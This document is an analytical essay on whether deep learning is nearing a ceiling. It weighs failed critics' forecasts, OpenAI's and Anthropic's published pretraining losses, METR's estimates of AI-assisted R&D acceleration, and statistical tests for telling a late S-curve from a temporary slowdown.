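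That is a serious argument about how long effort can keep growing, and its deadline is four years away. Zitron also wrote that Anthropic must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for the computing it has ordered. Todd puts the company's annualized revenue at around $65 billion in September 2026, so it would have to grow 2.7-fold. But the title was wrong if read as a claim about what AI models can do. Five months later, METR found that models could finish tasks that take people about a working week.

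Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 12-member 2026 panel was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. Smith (2026) lists the panel's conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. In the first, the panel attributes the main advances of the last five years to scaling, which it defines as building AI "using ever more compute and ever more data". It says this approach is running into data and compute constraints, which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and towards letting models compute for longer before they answer.

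The press account, Constantin's (2026) *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, was more dramatic. It reports that new high-quality data are running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason, and it does not predict a plateau. It also concludes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

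A shortage of text limits pretraining much more than it limits reinforcement learning. A shortage of affordable compute limits both, because training a model to reason and running it for longer also use a lot of compute. If compute is the tighter constraint, moving to reasoning will help only partly. The shift to reasoning also keeps half of what the panel defined as scaling, since it still depends on ever more compute.

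It is too early to judge a claim from November 2026, though OpenAI's loss data, published the same month, suggest that pretraining had not yet reached a firm limit. The previous panel erred in the opposite direction. A Stanford seminar on the new edition, announced in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), aimed to explain why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

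### Forecasts that expected too little or too much

In March 2025, the writer Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

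| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard maths problems | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

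The miss on FrontierMath is even larger when measured by the number of correct answers per error. A model that scores 32% gives about one correct answer for every two errors, while one that scores 94% gives almost 16 for every error, a 33-fold difference. Todd had not expected a score as high as 97% until 2030. He explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would continue or revert to the old one, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two.

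Todd had already argued for fast progress, so his conclusion suits him, but it is fairly credible because he counts his own forecasts among the failures. Most of the forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by this point, as Todd agrees.

Company leaders were the main group that expected too much. Todd judged them only slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18. The grades on AI Forecast Ledger, a site that assesses prominent public predictions, are much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked only one, gold at the mathematical olympiad, as correct. The other four were Hinton's about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the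 workforce that year.

The two verdicts differ partly because the site counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a small error. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are also too few to give a reliable success rate. An investor who borrowed money relying on these dates could have lost a lot, but neither a late forecast nor a failed warning is evidence about whether a ceiling exists.

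### Criticisms that have lasted

| Claim | Level | Evidence at the time | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2018: a wall may be near | Paradigm | Ten weaknesses, saturation in vision | No wall; some weaknesses remain |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Paradigm | Weak gains in reasoning and truthfulness | Wrong about reasoning; errors remain |
| Press, November 2024: larger models disappoint | Method | Private tests, unnamed staff | Right about pretraining then, misleading about AI |
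| Sutskever, December 2024: pretraining will end | Method | One internet's worth of text | Too vague to score |
| AAAI respondents, 2025: scaling will not give AGI | Undefined | Expert opinion | Open |
| Critics of GPT-5, August 2025: little more to come | Product design | Users' impressions | Wrong |
| Sutskever, November 2025: something is missing | Method | Poor generalization | Open |
| Zitron, June 2026: AI is slowing down | Industry finances | Debt and revenue | Open on money, wrong on ability |
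| AI100, November 2026: scaling is constrained | Method | Supply of data and compute | Open |

The failed claims predicted or strongly implied an end to large gains, while those that lasted mostly described a weakness without predicting that progress would stop.

Unreliability is the clearest example. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an even chance of completing tasks that take people at least 16 hours, but the best models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 3 hours. A company that needs dependable work therefore gets much less from the technology than it would expect from the 16-hour figure. However, the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time has also been rising. Marcus was right that deep learning makes errors, but he has not shown that it can't become more reliable.

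The abilities of AI models are also still very uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasts a gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad with a test of reading clocks, on which the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%. This gap supports critics who object to treating success in maths as proof of general ability, but it does not show that deep learning is exhausted, since an obvious weakness may be one of the easier things to improve.

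None of the claims about ability came with both a numerical threshold and a deadline, so critics can revise them afterwards. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics respond to each new result by saying that nobody ever doubted it and naming something AI has not yet done. Marcus had doubted one of these results. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon solve problems of this kind, and according to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

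Aaronson's complaint is fair when someone abandons a test they proposed. It is less fair to people who only ever doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, because no single result in maths settles that question. By the same reasoning, those people cannot treat one disappointing model as confirmation of their claim.

### What repeated false alarms prove

A false alarm is a good reason to put less trust in the same kind of evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that deep learning is near its ceiling. The analyst also believes that a disappointing flagship model would appear in 90% of cases where the ceiling is near, but in only 10% of cases where it is not. When such a model appears, the chance of a nearby ceiling rises to

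0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

After seeing disappointing models in 2024 and 2025 followed by rapid progress, the analyst might raise the chance of a disappointing model, if deep learning has not reached its limit, from 10% to 60%. The next disappointing model then raises the chance that deep learning has reached its limit from 5% to only about 7%. The record does not weaken other kinds of evidence to the same degree. Poor reviews of GPT-5, for instance, provide very little evidence about whether the electricity supply will run short.

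False alarms cannot show that deep learning has no limit, because a technology that does have one will usually prompt premature warnings before reaching it. If critics warn of a limit every year, the record up to 2026 will consist of premature warnings whether deep learning reaches its limit in 2030 or in 2060. Optical lithography drew premature warnings for decades before chipmakers replaced it for their finest layers.

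There are also fewer independent warnings about deep learning than there seem to be. Marcus made several of them, and the press reports of 2024 relied heavily on one unreleased OpenAI model. Counting them as many separate failures would exaggerate how much the record proves.

Companies also have less room to increase spending than they did at the time of the early warnings. In 2018 they could respond to a disappointing result by spending ten times as much on the next model, because training runs were tiny by today's standards. They can't do that indefinitely when a single run costs billions of dollars. The failure of Marcus's first warning therefore provides almost no evidence about whether anyone could afford a $1 trillion run, or what it would achieve.

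## OpenAI's slow pretraining progress from 2022 to 2025 and its recovery

When the press reported in late 2024 that OpenAI's pretraining progress had slowed, outsiders could not check the claim. OpenAI published the figures two years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, its models barely improved on pretraining loss for nearly three years after GPT-4, and then the loss fell quickly in 2026. This is the best-documented slowdown within deep learning, but its causes are still disputed.

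### The loss figures

The 13 losses Pachocki published on 22 November 2026 were all measured on the same sample of held-out OpenAI code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the approximate values and the abilities he associated with them. The three-decimal figures in the table come from Kaplan's reply, as reported by oaoage.

| Model | Release | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki associated with it |
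|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% | |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% | |
| A newer model | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open maths problems |

Each probability is e^(−loss), the geometric average over all the tokens in the sample. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.008 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3.

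Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. He says the recovery began with GPT-5.3 and notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the same data as confirming his argument from a year earlier. He is right about 2026, but OpenAI's released models did plateau, whatever the cause.

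Pachocki argues that falling loss has reliably preceded new abilities. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved maths problems for over a year. When loss reached about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in a company chat thread. He thinks a similar burst could happen in AI research from about 2027. He also expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

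The abilities in the table only weakly support that forecast, because Pachocki matched them to losses after the models existed. Reinforcement learning also improved over the same years and may have contributed to those abilities. He acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go.

### METR's two-segment fit

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Cotra and Denain report slopes that amount to

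loss = L − 0.022 × (t − b) before the break

loss = L − 0.156 × (t − b) after the break

Here t is the release date in years, b is the date of the break and L is the fitted loss at the break. The second slope is 7.1 times as steep as the first. METR left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so that model did not create the break.

Pachocki's forecast depends heavily on which slope is used. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the later rate and more than three years at the earlier one.

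The first line combines a fast period with a nearly flat one. Between GPT-4 and o3, loss fell by only about 0.004 a year, and the 2026 rate was about 40 times as fast. But OpenAI has said GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and GPT-4 in August 2022. If about half a year separated them, loss fell by about 0.16 a year over that period, almost exactly the 2026 rate. Two models with imprecise dates can't establish a trend, but they suggest the recovery may have been a return to an earlier pace.

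METR also discusses what additional data would help to interpret the break. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, and this is probably the most important gap. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and that the scaling exponent was 0.05. With no floor under the loss, GPT-4.5 should have reached 0.81, so its actual 0.876 would be a clear disappointment. With a floor of 0.6, the formula predicts

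0.6 + (0.91 − 0.6) × 10^(−0.05) = 0.876

and GPT-4.5 would have been exactly on trend. The published losses therefore cannot show whether scaling worked worse than expected.

### Failed scaling and a backlog of improvements

The pseudonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that public information explains most of the break. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. This let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research and use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw criticizes METR for omitting this explanation.

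OpenAI's leaders described events similarly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research. He had described Spud in the same terms, so the two are probably the same model. The timing is also plausible, since gw counts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

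But "failed" is too strong, because OpenAI did train GPT-4.5, and its loss was lower than any earlier model's. This account also does not easily explain why GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5's loss. Two years of research may have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach that loss. But most of the fall in loss came after GPT-5.5, so the backlog must have included ideas or computing capacity that OpenAI used only later, as gw's account allows.

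If this explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is used up. If the 0.76 model dates from about September 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year from GPT-4 onwards. A return towards that rate in 2027 would support gw's explanation, but two more years at 0.156 a year would be hard to attribute to work left over from 2024 and 2025.

### Help from AI in research

OpenAI's researchers had some help from AI. 虎嗅网 reports that one of them credited a key insight in the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra to discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Another said an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October.

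Given these dates, help from AI is a poor explanation for the start of the recovery. The recovery began in February, when agents still failed most such tasks, and the research behind February's models was done even earlier. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in later training. Help that became useful in spring could therefore have improved the models of late summer and autumn, but probably not those of February.

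A similar acceleration has happened without AI research help. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was because Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later. These scores measure capability, not loss, but the comparison shows why a doubling in speed is not enough to identify AI research help as the cause.

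### More code in the training data

Pachocki's test consists entirely of code. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data while developing coding agents, loss on the test would fall faster than loss on ordinary text. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training data as one of the routine choices that could still produce gains.

This could explain part of the break, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. Patel and Han showed that better data can bring large gains, but they judged models by general benchmarks, and a shift towards code might improve little besides performance on code. The breakthroughs in mathematics make it unlikely that OpenAI's models improved only at predicting code, although reinforcement learning also contributed to those results. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same models' losses on a fixed sample of ordinary prose.

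### Break points, dates and tokens

The size of the acceleration depends on which models are compared. Among models that set a record low, loss fell by 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to the 0.76 model, again assuming a date of September 2026 for the latter. That is a fourfold acceleration, compared with METR's sevenfold one. It also starts earlier than the fitted break, which was pulled towards 2026 by the higher loss of OpenAI's next models after GPT-4.5.

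dprkay found a similar sensitivity in METR's separate analysis of Anthropic's capability index, which put recent growth at 1.9 times the historical rate. Allowing for a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models reduced the change in slope to 1.63 times.

Mowshowitz also suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o dividing text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If GPT-4o's tokens were 5% longer on average, its loss of 0.904 per token would equal 0.904 / 1.05, or 0.861, per GPT-4 token. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05 instead of 0.006, and part of the plateau would be a measurement error. This could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

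Toby Ord worried that the whole shape of the graph might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. A small sample makes tiny differences unreliable, such as the 0.002 gap between GPT-4o and o3, but it is unlikely to produce a fall of more than 0.1.

### Anthropic's loss curve

If the recovery came only from OpenAI's backlog, other companies should not show a similar recovery. The Anthropic losses that Kaplan published on 4 December also fall over time, though only their slope is comparable with OpenAI's.

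凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. So at least two companies were making large pretraining gains in late 2026, and OpenAI's earlier difficulties cannot explain Anthropic's gains. Better AI assistants could have helped both companies, but so could new chips or ideas that spread between them.

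Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each to train, often far less. That is at most about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so larger training runs are not the main explanation for Anthropic's improvement. Much of it must have come from better methods and data.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released over about eight months, also had nearly equal losses, as one would expect if Anthropic built all three on the same pretrained model. OpenAI probably built GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on a single pretrained model. If so, their nearly equal losses do not reflect repeated failures to improve pretraining, because OpenAI pretrained only one model.

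### Why capability scores did not follow the loss

Capability scores and pretraining loss began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, in the middle of OpenAI's flat period in pretraining. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, both that index and METR's index, the MCI, stayed on trend.

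On 5 December, METR proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and its capability measures (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). It proposed that models differ in how much they gain from using many output tokens to write out long chains of work before answering. This would raise their scores on capability tests without being measured by pretraining loss.

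An index could hide a break in pretraining progress. Suppose it rises 15 points in 2025, with 1 point from better pretraining and 14 from better use of long outputs. If pretraining adds 7 points in 2026 and long outputs add 8, the index rises 15 points again, even though pretraining's contribution has grown sevenfold.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports. It could be tested by making every model answer briefly, which should make the 2026 break in scores clearer. An OpenAI study published on 10 November offers some support. According to 虎嗅网, it found that as models' pretraining loss fell, they became better at complex reasoning without writing out the steps.

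### What outsiders could have concluded in late 2024

In late 2024, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's pretraining progress had slowed and that its next large model had disappointed the company. To conclude that pretraining had reached a limit, they would have needed evidence that OpenAI had done much larger runs properly and gained almost nothing from them.

Knowing the released models' losses, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, would probably have reinforced the mistaken belief that there was a limit. The most important withheld fact was why the loss had barely improved. If gw is right, OpenAI had been struggling to make larger runs work, so the flat stretch was weak evidence about what a successful one would achieve. GPT-4.5's loss would also have helped, because it showed that a larger model still predicted the test code better.

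Even the release of GPT-4.5 did not make this visible. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI judged the model mainly by its loss on held-out internal code because it considered public benchmarks unreliable. Outsiders had to judge the finished product, and the review *On GPT-4.5* praised its knowledge and writing but advised readers to use something else for reasoning or code.

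Released models don't show whether a company could have trained better ones. That is a reason to doubt a claimed limit, but it is not evidence that a better model was possible, since a company at a real limit would release similar models.

Comparing companies also would not have shown in 2024 whether pretraining was near a limit. The press reported slow progress at Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so several well-funded firms seemed to be stalling independently, which is normally one of the better signs of a limit. To check, an outsider would have needed to know how much compute each company's largest successful run had used and what loss it had reached.

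## Telling a late S-curve from a temporary slowdown

OpenAI's released models would have looked much the same in 2024 if pretraining had been exhausted, so they did little to distinguish exhaustion from a temporary slowdown. An analyst needs results that are likely under one and unlikely under the other. Six tests can provide such results, at least in principle.

### Six tests and how they mislead

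| Test | Expected if exhausted | Expected if only delayed | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did effort keep growing while gains shrank? | Yes | No, effort fell or went elsewhere first | Developers, though outsiders can estimate spending |
| Do results fall short of the scaling law? | Larger models keep falling short, even when well trained | Models match the law for the compute they used, or recover after a bad run | Developers |
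| Do independent developers slow together? | They stall at about the same performance | They stall at different levels | Anyone, from public tests |
| Do several uncapped measures agree? | All of them flatten | Some keep rising | Testing organizations |
| Does removing a named bottleneck restore progress? | No | Yes | Developers and their suppliers |
| Does a rival improve faster per unit of effort? | Yes, and extra effort on the old technology achieves little | Usually not | Scattered among small groups |

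The effort test fails when an analyst counts spending that does not go toward research. If a laboratory doubles its computing budget from $10 billion to $20 billion but uses the extra $10 billion to serve customers, its research effort has not grown. Smaller gains per dollar are not enough to show that a technology is near its ceiling, because performance that rises with the logarithm of effort also improves less with each extra dollar, yet has no ceiling. To indicate a late S-curve, the gains have to shrink even while research effort keeps growing by the same percentage.

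A model can match its scaling law exactly and still be near exhaustion. Suppose the lowest loss the law allows is 0.60, the current loss is 0.62 and the exponent is 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes 29% of the remaining 0.02, so the loss falls by only 0.006, as the law predicts. A badly tuned training run will fall short of the law even if large improvements are still possible.

When several developers slow down, the performance level at which they stall is more informative than the date. A real limit would stop them at about the same level, even if they reached it in different years, whereas a chip shortage would stop them at about the same time, whatever their level. The press reports of late 2024 established the timing but not the levels. Similar levels can also mislead, because companies that copy one another's methods tend to reach similar performance even without a real limit.

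Two uncapped measures can agree because they share a weakness. If both consist mainly of tasks that a computer can grade, they may both keep rising after progress on other work has stopped.

The bottleneck test may be the most informative, because the two hypotheses predict opposite results. But removing one bottleneck may only expose another, as when a company buys more chips and then can't get the power to run them. Developers also tend to change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what restored progress. The results are easier to interpret if one company removes the bottleneck before its competitors do.

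A young rival often improves quickly just because it starts from a low base. It may also be better than a technology that still has room to improve, as nylon may have been when it replaced rayon in tyres. The test therefore needs its second half, which checks whether the old technology still responds to extra effort.

### Combining the results as odds

None of these tests is decisive, so an analyst has to combine them. One way is to start with the odds of exhaustion before seeing any results and multiply them by a factor for each result:

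new odds = old odds × factor 1 × factor 2 × …

factor = probability of the result if exhausted / probability of the result if only delayed

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an analyst initially gives a stalled technology a 20% chance of being exhausted (odds of 1 to 4), then gets three results.

| Result | Probability if exhausted | Probability if delayed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
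| Gains shrank while effort grew | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Several developers slowed together | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Progress resumed after a bottleneck was removed | 5% | 50% | 1/10 |

The new odds are

1/4 × 3 × 2 × 1/10 = 0.15

and the probability of exhaustion is 0.15 / 1.15, or about 13%. After the first two results alone it would have been 60%. If the developers had introduced a new method at the same time as they removed the bottleneck, the third result would be much less informative. With a factor of 1/2 instead of 1/10, the probability would be 43%.

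Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one takes the earlier results into account. Suppose that when a technology with shrinking gains and growing effort is only delayed, the cause is usually an industry-wide shortage. Other developers would then probably slow down too, whichever hypothesis is true. The second factor might be 1.2 instead of 2, and the probability after two results would be 47% instead of 60%.

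Treating related news reports as independent can cause a much larger error. If three newspapers report disappointing models and the analyst gives each report a factor of 3, the combined factor is 27 and the probability rises from 20% to 87%. If all three relied on the same source, the second and third reports add no evidence, so the combined factor is only 3 and the probability is 43%.

### The capability index since 2024

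These tests are designed to explain a slowdown, but Epoch AI's index shows no clear slowdown. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the models that set a record on release, one for reasoning models and one for models without reasoning training. The line for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the other, and it started almost 5 points higher.

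The pace has been steady since then. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Fable 5's record had stood for 84 days when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September. That wait was not unusual, since the twelve earlier waits between records averaged 53 days and two were longer than 84. It could still easily have been mistaken for the start of a plateau. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, the score the trend line gives for late September.

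Other measures show a smaller speed-up or none. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, less than half the speed-up in the index. Of the four measures that Epoch AI tested for acceleration, one, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed none. For each of the other three, several kinds of accelerating curve fitted well, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. dprkay suggests that the index may be biased towards straight lines, because researchers write new benchmarks in response to the latest models and companies train their models with benchmarks in mind.

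The steady line also doesn't show rising costs. Investment in computing hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if a company gains 14 points every year while its spending grows that fast, each point costs 2.5 times as much as the year before. Gains per dollar are falling quickly, but total gains, which the first test measures, are not.

### Whether each company sped up only once

If AI is now speeding up AI research, progress could keep accelerating. But if each company got a one-time boost from reinforcement learning, progress may slow once that boost runs out. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

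METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

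METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI, though other factors were probably more important in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on the fifth test. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

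nostalgebraist argues that the record does not require a feedback loop. If AI had accelerated the industry again in 2025, on top of the doubling in 2024, the best scores should now be rising about four times as fast as before reasoning models. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace only once, perhaps when they scaled up reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's public scores fit this fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Fable 5. OpenAI's best score rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, then by 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 until April 2026. OpenAI also had capable coding agents in the second period, but its pace barely changed. These rates can't settle the dispute because they depend on a few models whose scores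 are each uncertain by about 3 points.

METR's estimate also drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. nostalgebraist's account would also explain the drop, since the other developers had already sped up before October 2025, which raised the earlier pace.

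A one-off jump in level is harder to defend than a one-off change in pace. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single step up, with no change in pace, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. But the unreleased models that METR examined kept improving too quickly for a single step to explain.

The rate of improvement over the next year should help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic sped up only once, its scores should keep rising at roughly the present rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If better AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the scores should start rising faster again.

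Growth in the index could also slow. The commenter Popst argues that the acceleration may be temporary because companies are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. A company can easily raise a method's share of its training budget from 1% to 10%, but it can't repeat that tenfold increase once the method takes up half the budget. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share may already be too large to double again. If so, growth could fall back towards 6 points a year, its rate before reasoning models. That would mean only that a one-off boost had ended, though it would feel like a plateau to anyone used to 14 points a year.

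### Faster progress with falling returns

Even if METR is right that AI help has doubled the pace, the returns to research effort have probably fallen. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much extra research labour a doubling requires. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth in effective compute, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Testing new methods also takes compute, which she treats as equally important as labour:

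speed-up in methods = √(increase in labour)

Speeding up methods two- to threefold therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers moving at this pace also use up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold.

All of this is uncertain, and the square root comes from a very simple model. But if ten times the labour makes methods improve three times as fast, each unit of labour achieves less than a third as much as before. Cotra adds that AI's contribution would have to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Capability scores alone would therefore show acceleration, even though someone inside the company who counted the AI agents' work would see sharply diminishing returns.

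### Work that a computer cannot mark

The strongest evidence of continuing progress comes from tasks with clear answers. Reinforcement learning works best on these because a computer can check millions of attempts and reward the good ones. It is much harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

METR tried to measure this kind of work in its November update. Besides the longer tasks behind its finding about week-long work, Kinniment and colleagues included some that depended on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

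These are serious weaknesses, but each result is a single measurement, which can't show whether improvement has stopped. METR's count of useful designs also resembles an all-or-nothing score, which can stay at zero while the underlying skill improves. To find out whether progress had stopped, METR would have to give the same tasks to older and newer models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from Epoch AI's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections did between June and October.

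That is good evidence against using the index to predict when AI will do ordinary jobs. It is weaker evidence of exhaustion, because performance on real work was still improving. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October. If scores on checkable tasks kept rising while performance on other work stayed the same for several generations of models, that would suggest that reinforcement learning with automatic marking had reached its limit as a way of improving judgement, though other training methods might still work.

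### Why acceleration does not mean the ceiling is far away

A logistic curve is steepest halfway up, so a technology that follows one improves fastest when it has already used up half its potential. The doubled pace therefore doesn't show that any ceiling is distant.

Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 points and a growth rate of 1 per year, and has just reached 50. Its gains over the last three years were 7.2, 15.0 and 23.1 points, so an analyst would see rapid acceleration and no hint of a limit. Over the next three years it will gain 23.1, 15.0 and 7.2 points, reaching 95.

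Growing effort can keep performance accelerating well past the midpoint. The hypothetical technology in the first section reached half its ceiling after $100 million of research. If its developers then spend $5 million, $15 million and $40 million in successive years, performance rises by 6.2, 16.9 and 22.2 points. The gains grow every year, but after the third year only 4.7 points remain before the ceiling. The budget in this example grows about as fast as investment in AI hardware has.

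Acceleration is some evidence against immediate exhaustion. With constant effort, a technology on a single logistic curve accelerates only in the first half of its rise, so one that is accelerating has at least as much left to gain as it has gained so far. But effort in AI has not been constant, and reinforcement learning may be a second curve on top of pretraining, whose height is hard to predict from its steep part.

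### Whether anyone would notice a rival

No other kind of system is currently improving as quickly as deep learning on general tasks. This is slight evidence against exhaustion, since a successor often becomes visible around the time the old technology reaches its limits. But the evidence is much weaker if nearly all funding and researchers are devoted to neural networks, because a promising rival might get too little support to produce strong results.

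Neural networks themselves were in this position around 2000, when their poor reputation kept researchers away. Rivals to deep learning now face a larger obstacle, because demonstrating them convincingly may require computing power that only a few companies own.

A rival might also be good at something the current measures leave out. Epoch AI's index combines benchmarks written mostly for language models. A system that learned from video to handle physical objects could do badly on them and still lead to a successor, much as the first 5.25-inch disk drives looked like a step backwards in capacity.

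Using AI to do research may narrow the search further. Narayanan warned that researchers who rely on similar models may arrive at similar ideas. An AI research assistant trained on the existing literature will probably help most with existing methods.

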